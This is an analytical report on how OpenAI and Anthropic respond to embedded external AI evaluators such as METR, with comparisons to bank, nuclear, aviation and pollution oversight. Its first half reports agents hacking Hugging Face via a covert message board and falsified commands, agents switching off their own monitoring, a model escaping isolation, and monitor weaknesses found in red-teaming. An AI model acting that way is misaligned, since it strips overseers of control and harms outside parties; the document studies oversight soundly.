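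OpenAI improved its experiments but was less forthcoming about how it would judge the results. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", and OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, possible threats and safeguards together. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them.

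Outsiders can check this case better than most because METR compared its recommendations with the published paper, and OpenAI listed in the model card which ones it had implemented and which it had not adopted. But METR had to remove a comparison of the paper with its earlier draft because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. That comparison concerned the criteria for "High", the subject of the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met.

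### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a full draft with a small METR team on 20 August 2025. Anthropic later shared an internal review and some unpublished test data. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

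One item on the checklist concerned how Anthropic had trained the models' reasoning. Monitors rely on that reasoning, and a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and published more on the subject when it later released another model, Haiku 4.5.

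This case is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can change a developer's mind about its own model. Anthropic had already given a different answer and looked again because METR asked. Anthropic might eventually have found the mistake, but it was about to publish a report that relied partly on being able to read the models' reasoning.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed. Anthropic had dealt with many by revising the report and with others by answering questions. METR published its review on 28 October, 69 days after it received the draft.

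The public has to take part of this on trust, because METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist or verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. METR had planned to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

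METR's final version still included a significant objection to Anthropic's alignment tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and METR thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule this out. The same problem was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR also noticed some minor misbehaviour by the model that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Anthropic may not have ignored the earlier criticism, since building a test that a capable model will not recognise is a research problem and takes longer than rewriting an overconfident sentence.

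METR reviewed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February 2026, and Anthropic's revision of it, dated 3 March. On 12 March it published both reviews with an account of how they differed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the revision, but advised readers to start with its review of the original. That was sensible, because people who read only the review of the revision would not learn how good Anthropic's first attempt had been.

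METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model. The review came too late to affect that decision, though it could improve later reports and perhaps later decisions.

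### The weak case on automated research

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. On 8 May, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully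 automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR found Anthropic's argument weak but believed its conclusion, so Anthropic could respond by writing a better argument without changing how it used the model.

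Anthropic planned some changes to the section, and METR took these into account in its updated review. METR also wanted a larger survey with more precise answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, again had a section on automated research. METR published its review of that section on 5 November.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR examine the subject again after such an unfavourable verdict, though that is not the same as following METR's advice. METR's separate report on the speed of Anthropic's research, also published on 5 November, is a better sign. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores and records of computing power for it as well as staff surveys, which was much closer to the range of evidence METR had wanted in May. But METR did the analysis, and Anthropic's decision to provide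 the data may have had nothing to do with the May review.

METR published both reviews of the sections on automated research more than two months after the month Anthropic put on the reports. By the time a review finds a serious mistake, Anthropic may have been using the model, or a stronger one, for months.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can report a fault directly to the engineers who maintain the system. David Rein of METR did this in March 2026, when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems. He concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks but would miss others, and that models at the time usually lacked the knowledge to exploit its weaknesses.

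Within 24 hours, Anthropic fixed the bug that had left subagents unmonitored. By the end of March, when METR first wrote about the exercise, the company had also patched some of the other vulnerabilities. METR did not publish how many Rein had found or how many remained, so outsiders cannot work out what proportion Anthropic fixed. The 24-hour figure is for a single bug, and a weakness that required redesigning part of the system would presumably have taken much longer to fix.

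Rein also left Anthropic with records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a small test of whether a model can tell good ideas for an attack from bad ones. METR expected Anthropic to use both to improve its monitoring. They could remain useful after engineers have forgotten the individual bugs, because Anthropic can test each new monitor on the same attacks.

The exercise's effect on Anthropic's safety is hard to tell. Rein said the company was already working on security improvements, which he expected to make one of his main scenarios unlikely. If that scenario is now impossible, Anthropic's own engineers may deserve much of the credit. The exercise did check the company's written claims. METR reported that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, a finding that a reviewer working only from documents could not have established.

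Rein's visit ended before anyone could see how well the repairs lasted. The METR team now working at Anthropic could retest the old faults and publish how many are still fixed. This would take much less time than a new investigation and would give outsiders their first independent evidence of whether such repairs last.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine a real incident in the summer of 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how a planned two-day visit turned into three visits:

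1. From 29 to 31 July, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They wrote a first report and asked how the company had put the data together.
2. On 5 and 6 August, they returned to settle those questions and run more experiments. In their second report they warned that the data was incomplete.
3. On 15 and 16 August, they received a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, from agents that had used an unauthorised message board to organise the attack.

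The sets overlapped, and the team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. It used roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, which also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The investigators' complaints had a quick effect on the investigation. OpenAI had them back five days after the first visit and nine days after the second, and gave them better data on the third visit. This improved their conclusions. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

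The transcripts were missing some activity and contained falsified commands. They also did not show when an agent had taken each action. The team had to reconstruct the times, and OpenAI supplied 20 exact ones so the team could check its method.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It sometimes described the attackers too charitably, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Another developer's model might have been safer for some of the reading, or at least useful as a check.

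It is much less clear what the investigation changed at OpenAI. The company published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI based its report partly on the outside investigation, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and were not assigned to check it. The public mostly depends on OpenAI's account of what happened before and after the attack.

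OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed on a scope that left out safeguards and the company's planned remedies. On 28 July, the day before the two sides settled the terms, METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover. The list included how the behaviour arose in training and how the developer could address it, but the agreed questions covered neither. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents had done, but they had little basis for advising OpenAI on what to fix. It would be unfair to fault OpenAI for ignoring advice that nobody had asked the investigators to give, though it had agreed to a scope that made such advice unlikely. About five weeks after the report, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the investigation, so any later follow-up would have to proceed without him.

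### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

Rein was by then at OpenAI, where he and Adam Kaufman of Redwood reviewed the monitoring of internal agents from 21 July to 11 August. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) say that they could read the company's code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and they published a summary on 22 October. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, and found that agents could in principle avoid or switch off parts of the system.

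OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this, and nobody has published the dates of the repairs. The repairs may have taken a day, as Anthropic's fix for one bug did, or until October. OpenAI's statement covered only production safeguards, so it may not include faults in tools that the company considers experimental.

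Punto Informatico's *OpenAI: vulnerabilità nel sistema di monitoraggio AI* reports that the evaluators also recommended that OpenAI check on agents while they work and not only when they finish, confirm that the monitoring is running, test it regularly, and separate it better from the agents. A week later OpenAI described its own programme of simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, so it appears to agree about regular testing. It has not published a list of the recommendations it adopted and declined, though it did so for gpt-oss.

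There is some reason to want an independent check. Punto Informatico also reports that OpenAI confirmed in the autumn that agents running on two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had switched off the monitoring system. This doesn't prove that any patches failed, because the agents may have acted before OpenAI installed them or found a weakness that Rein and Kaufman had missed. An evaluator with access to the repaired system could find out which explanation is correct.

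### Why OpenAI expanded its monitoring

By the end of October OpenAI was monitoring far more of its agents' activity than it had in July. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a system with several layers of automated review and human responders. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

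The outside review did not prompt OpenAI to start expanding its monitoring, although the company published its description of the expansion a week after the evaluators' summary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day before the review started, reported that the company had already added monitoring of agents' whole sequences of actions after a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use. OpenAI made further changes during the review.

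The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a much more urgent reason to act. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring considerably after the attack. In August, Altman said the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz. At the time, OpenAI was also holding back its largest reinforcement learning runs until it had better safeguards.

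The attack began in cybersecurity evaluations that had no monitors, and OpenAI now monitors such evaluations, which suggests that the attack prompted the wider coverage. Rein and Kaufman's findings seem to have prompted repairs to the existing system, where they had found particular faults that OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI said their findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system", according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times.

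The attack and the review both contributed to the wider monitoring, but the attack was probably the main reason for it, and the review mostly improved what OpenAI was already building. Rein and Kaufman may also have influenced the new design in conversations with engineers, but OpenAI has not published anything that would separate their influence from its own plans.

Outsiders also cannot tell how well the new system works. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the attack with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped in the recording, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of this test. The test was also easier than a new attack would be, because OpenAI's engineers had studied the incident and the recorded agents could not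 react to the monitors.

In a more persuasive case from September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. This was a success, but OpenAI chose which case to describe, and one success doesn't show how many other incidents the monitors missed.

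It has since become more important to know whether OpenAI's monitors miss any kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's main ways of measuring alignment. If the monitors do miss something, OpenAI may also overestimate how well its models behave. METR's planned second assessment of the monitoring would be a good opportunity to check.

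### How far to trust this record

The table shows who has confirmed the developers' main responses.

| Engagement | Main response | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss tests | Adopted eight or nine of 17 recommendations | METR, using the published paper |
| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report | Corrected its account of training and revised the text | METR, which saw successive drafts |
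| Anthropic, reports of February 2026 | Prepared revisions | METR, which reviewed the originals and took account of the changes |
| Anthropic, agent monitoring | Fixed one bug in a day and patched some other vulnerabilities | METR reported the repairs but described no retest |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Gave investigators more data and time | The investigators, who used them |
| OpenAI, agent monitoring | Said it had patched all vulnerabilities in production safeguards | Only OpenAI |

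Outsiders know least about the repairs companies make to their internal software, which are also the repairs most likely to prevent an accident. Anyone can reread a company's published paper, but its internal software changes constantly, and an evaluator who has left cannot see whether a repair is still in place.

There are also few cases, and the developers chose them. A company that expects to handle criticism well has more reason to invite evaluators than one that intends to ignore them, so the record probably makes the industry look more responsive than it is. METR worked on all of these engagements, and Rein worked on both monitoring reviews. Developers might respond differently to an evaluator with less experience or a weaker reputation. Google and Meta also gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report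 is a poor guide to which responds best.

No developer has published figures comparing how often it repairs faults reported by external evaluators with how often it repairs those reported by its own staff, though developers could work this out from their records. Suppose a developer repairs eight of every ten faults that evaluators report. If it repairs the same share of those its staff report, the evaluators are useful because they find additional faults. If it repairs only four of every ten from its staff, the developer seems to find outsiders' reports harder to ignore.

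The most serious limitation of this evidence is that developers could address the findings with a revised paragraph, an extra experiment or a few days of engineering. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in its reviews of the pilot report and the two reports of February 2026, so it gave the company no reason to withdraw a model. OpenAI took the much larger step of holding back training, but it was responding to incidents. None of the published accounts describes a developer delaying a release or suspending a model because an evaluator told it to. The record is therefore good evidence that developers will fix a bug shown to them, but very weak evidence about what they would do if an evaluator found that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

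Better records would at least help with the smaller findings. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then to report on its progress. Evaluators would list the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, so it is practical for tests of a model. A detailed list of security faults could help an attacker, but a developer could still publish how many faults evaluators reported, when it repaired them and how many the evaluators retested.

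## Evidence from banks, nuclear plants, aircraft makers and auditors

AI developers have hosted embedded evaluators for less than a year, but banks and nuclear plants have had government inspectors on site for decades. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing among the industries with on-site inspection. These precedents show that inspectors can work inside a company without stopping its operations. It is harder to establish whether inspectors make a company safer, and most research on that question concerns banks.

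### How bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work

American bank examiners work for government agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, while the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and state regulators divide the rest, according to Correia, Luck and Verner's *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025). Examiners visit most banks periodically and work at the largest ones all year. Federal law (12 USC 481) lets OCC examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 and report to their agency, which can make the bank admit losses or change how it operates. Regulators can close a bank that is no longer viable.

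Nuclear resident inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually two or more at each site, and report to one of its regional offices. The federal rule on their access, 10 CFR 50.70, is close to what AI evaluators have been asking for. A plant must give resident inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to regular employees', subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors cannot shut down a reactor themselves, but the NRC can order a shutdown or fine the operator.

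| | Bank examiners | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Law | Agreement with Anthropic |
| What they can see | All of the bank's affairs | Roughly what plant employees can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see, with exclusions |
| Who receives findings | Their agency and the bank | The NRC, the operator and usually the public | Anthropic, and the public after redactions |
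| What can happen if the company refuses to act | Orders, penalties or closure | Fines or a shutdown order | METR can publish its findings |

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners, whose ratings and reports are confidential. But Anthropic does not have to change anything in response to a critical report.

The number of inspectors differs greatly between banking and nuclear power. Correia and colleagues cite an estimate that the OCC has more than 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. The nuclear example is more encouraging for a team of six, but resident inspectors can call on specialists from the regional office, and the equipment they inspect changes much more slowly than an AI developer's software.

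### Whether an inspector's presence reduces risk

Regulators tend to watch risky companies more closely, so comparing closely watched companies with others can make inspection look harmful. A better test needs a loss of inspectors that is unrelated to the companies they inspect. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found such a case among American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers.

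The thrifts' supervisors worked for regional Federal Home Loan Banks. In September 1983 the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. In its supervision division, 37 of the 48 people resigned. Only two field supervisors remained, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Normal supervision did not return for about two years.

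Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere, which followed the same regulations. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose risky loans rose from 10% to 16% of assets in the affected district and from 9% to 11% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. The subtraction removes influences that changed both groups equally, such as the national deregulation of thrifts' lending shortly before the move.

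The thrifts that lost their supervisors increased their riskier property investments, on average, by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets more than other thrifts did. By the end of 1985 the difference was over 7 points. They also grew 15% to 21% faster.

The thrifts' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, improved slightly, but much of the improvement came from accounting items such as goodwill. Without these items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other thrifts. Someone who read only the headline figures would have thought the thrifts were becoming safer. This is good evidence for letting evaluators check on site what a developer says about itself, because a questionnaire or risk report can mislead in the same way.

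Kandrac and Schlusche tested several other explanations. Commercial banks in the same district had different supervisors and showed no similar change. The result also held when they excluded Texas, which had a property boom, and when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states whose economies depended little on oil. The study's published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reports the same overall pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche both worked at the Federal Reserve Board, itself a bank supervisor, but these checks make it hard to dismiss their result as self-serving.

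By one estimate, the loss of supervision caused roughly 24 additional failures and cost the insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the finding that risky lending increased, because it comes from applying the relationship between risky investments and failure in other districts to the extra risk in this one.

Early in 1986, other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week operation. The additional risk-taking stopped when they arrived, even though they knew little about the individual thrifts. The operation led to a surge of enforcement actions and more than 500 referrals to federal prosecutors. A short visit can therefore have a large effect, at least if the visitors are numerous and have legal powers.

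The thrifts also had examiners, who worked for the federal board in Washington, separately from the supervisors. Examiners searched a thrift's books for rule violations but could not ask it to correct anything. Supervisors could judge whether its loans were sound and press its directors to change its practices. Far fewer examiners than supervisors left, yet risk-taking still rose sharply. This may mean that collecting facts achieves little without someone who can act on them. But the number of examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day, so the study cannot show whether risk-taking rose because supervisors with authority left or because thrifts were examined less.

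In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied a milder change, the closure of OCC field offices. They used old telephone directories to locate the offices between 1984 and 2014, according to their summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Banks whose office closed still had a supervisor, but usually one further away.

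After a closure, a bank's ratio of capital to assets fell by about 3.7% more than at unaffected banks in the same metropolitan area. A ratio of 8%, for example, would fall to about 7.7%. The affected banks raised dividends by 10% more than unaffected banks did, and they had not suffered unusual losses. They were also more likely to fail two to three years later. The increase was small, at about three to five additional failures per 10,000 banks per quarter, according to slides that Gopalan and colleagues presented in 2017.

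According to the slides, the OCC usually closed a small office because a larger one nearby was losing business, so the closures were not simply a response to trouble at the small office's banks. The slides also report no effect on state-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks became more cautious by a similar amount.

Critics of on-site inspection worry about capture, in which inspectors come to favour the companies they oversee. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of having inspectors close to companies outweighed this danger on average. Capture may still have done serious harm at some offices, but the result is a good reason not to keep evaluators at a distance merely to protect their independence.

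Inspection may not be worthwhile if it makes companies much less productive, and the evidence from banks is mixed. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compared banks that received extra attention because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere. The closely watched banks held less risky loans and had less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Correia and colleagues, however, found that banks under stricter supervision lent less during the 2008 financial crisis. The findings may differ because the first study examined how much attention supervisors gave banks and the second examined how strict they were.

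### Who assigns and pays the auditor

Correia and colleagues could measure the effect of strictness because state and federal examiners took turns leading examinations of some banks, and federal examiners tended to give the same bank worse ratings. The schedule rather than the bank determined which kind of examiner came next when the crisis began.

Banks assigned a stricter examiner admitted more losses and paid lower dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%. Many of the banks that failed would probably have done so anyway, so this doesn't necessarily favor leniency. Regulators closed them about a year earlier than failing banks with more lenient examiners, and each failure cost the insurance fund less.

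Two competent examiners can reach conclusions about similar banks that lead to very different outcomes. If banks could pick their examiners, they would have a strong reason to pick lenient ones. AI developers do choose their evaluators, and those evaluators have more room to differ because no rules for AI assessments are as detailed as those for bank examinations.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in a two-year field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

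For a randomly selected group of plants, the experimenters changed several things together:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they had other people repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, which matters more because the better reports could have gone unused. They presumably did so because the state regulator could punish them and now had accurate readings.

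This experiment is the strongest evidence on how auditors' incentives affect what they report, because plants were chosen at random for the new system. But it changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show what any one change would achieve alone, including whether paying evaluators from a neutral fund would be enough.

The improvement is also unlikely to be as large in AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat were reporting false numbers, and nobody has shown anything similar among AI evaluators, so there may be less to correct. A second auditor can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two careful evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

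Repeat checking is the easiest of these practices to copy. After an evaluator submits its results, a second organisation could choose a tenth of the tests at random and rerun them. This would require only brief access, and the evaluator would have a reason to be careful with every test because it wouldn't know which ones would be repeated.

### Whether it helps to report to the board

The case for sending findings to the board depends on directors having less reason than managers to hide them. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined this idea in American banks. They recorded who each bank's chief risk officer, the executive in charge of controlling risk, reported to in 2006, then compared the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

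Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than other banks, depending on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse. These differences are large compared with the average bank's loss in this part of the study, which was about 26% of its stock market value.

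However, they depend on very few banks. Of the 85 banks with the necessary information, only seven had an officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 percentage points better than the rest of its group, it alone would have raised the group's average by 10 points.

Cautious banks may have been more likely to have their risk officers report to the board, and their caution could have protected them in the crisis whatever their reporting lines. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the banks could affect the results and that they had no good way to rule this out. Stock returns are also an indirect measure of whether a risk officer's warnings reached anyone.

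Another of their findings is relevant to the board committees in the White House accord. Banks with a risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. By the main estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to cancel out the disadvantage. Only about 20 banks had such a committee, so the number is not a target to copy, but the finding does suggest that a committee's existence is weak evidence of its usefulness.

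*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with a contrary result. In it, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud, reporting either to management or to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Those who reported to the committee rated the risk lower. They saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to directors than to managers.

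A likely reason is that directors react more strongly to bad news, and management may then blame the auditor. A manager who hears about a problem privately can fix it without embarrassment. If the auditor tells the board first, the manager has to explain the problem to the people who can fire them. That manager may still decide the auditor's next promotion.

The two results support conflicting advice about whom staff should report to, but both could be accurate if directors respond better to warnings but receive milder ones. Norman and colleagues measured what auditors would report, which is closer to the problem a safety researcher faces, and their experiment did not rely on a handful of banks. But auditors judging a case in an experiment do not risk their jobs, so they may act differently at work.

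The experiment suggests that giving a developer's own safety staff a reporting line to the board can backfire if management still controls their careers. The risk is smaller for an embedded evaluator because the developer does not set their salary or promotion, although it can end the assessment. The result also supports sending every report to both managers and directors, because sending one to the board would then not look like an accusation.

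### Three failures with inspectors in place

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had worked at the plant throughout.

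Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had seen some signs of the corrosion but did not recognise what they meant. Boric acid had built up on equipment, and rust particles kept clogging filters inside the reactor building. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have identified the corrosion but had received inaccurate and incomplete information from its inspections.

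In late 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracks by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency let the operator, FirstEnergy, run it until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced this decision. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

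Even inspectors with legal access can therefore miss evidence available to them, and an agency with the power to close a plant may hesitate to use it. The false statements are a particular concern for AI evaluators, who often depend on a developer's answers. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither of the top two levels was feasible yet.

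The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervisors inside some of the country's largest banks before the 2008 crisis. Its president, William Dudley, later asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why the supervisors had not done more. Beim's confidential 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too readily to banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. The search for consensus weakened their conclusions. One person told him that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen regulatory capture set in.

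The supervisors had ample access and legal authority. They struggled to speak firmly about the problems they noticed, and much of the pressure against doing so came from inside their own institution. An evaluation organisation could develop the same habits, and METR has already acknowledged leaving out some criticism. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to disagree. An evaluation organisation could make disagreement easier by letting a team member publish a dissent when colleagues want softer wording.

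New hires alone may not change an institution's habits. Carmen Segarra examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, which hired her in 2011 and fired her after about seven months. She said she was fired for refusing to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out part of its certification work, because they know the aircraft well and the agency has too few engineers. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this work, although they were supposed to protect the FAA's interests.

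Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty data from a single sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of the software, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act on behalf of the FAA knew about this test and had not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

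Congress changed the system in December 2020 without ending it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each representative and assign its own specialists to advise them. It also forbids managers to interfere with the representatives' work and guarantees their right to talk directly to the FAA, though Boeing still pays them.

Boeing's representatives work for Boeing, so they are more like a developer's own safety staff than like METR's evaluators, who work for a separate organization. The law is a useful model for protecting such staff because it lets a company keep paying people while removing some of its control over them. A developer could adopt similar rules and guarantee its safety staff the right to speak to evaluators, which would make it harder for managers to cut off contact.

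### What carries over without legal powers

The bank studies are good evidence that inspectors reduce risk when they can both see problems and help force a remedy, but they cannot show how much inspectors would achieve if they could only see problems. Correia and colleagues found that more than 80% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had first faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of those that survived. A thrift manager in 1983 knew that a federal agency backed a supervisor's polite request. An Anthropic manager who turns down METR's advice faces, at worst, a critical report, so it would be a mistake to expect embedded evaluators to restrain developers as much as supervisors restrained thrifts.

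The informational benefit depends less on legal power. Correia and colleagues found that banks often revised their financial statements just after an examination. These revisions could account for up to half of the decline in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. Examiners can insist on such corrections, but they first have to find the mistakes. Anthropic corrected its account of how it trained its models' reasoning after METR questioned it, though no law required the correction. Evaluators can reasonably expect to improve what a developer knows and publishes, especially when the correction is easy to make.

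The effect found in Gujarat should have the same direction at AI developers, because a developer and an evaluator can agree by contract to independent assignment and repeat checks. But better reports may not lead to safer conduct, because no regulator is ready to act on them as one was in Gujarat. Evidence on reporting lines is too weak and contradictory to settle whether safety staff should report to the board. The better argument for giving evaluators access to the board is that directors can overrule the chief executive.

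A contract could also give evaluators a small part of the power they lack. Before an assessment begins, the developer could promise to suspend internal use of a model if the evaluator found that the model's agents could switch off their own monitoring, and to resume only after a successful retest. The evaluator could announce any breach. This would be much weaker than an NRC shutdown order, but the developer would find it harder to dismiss the fault as unimportant after agreeing in advance how to respond to it.

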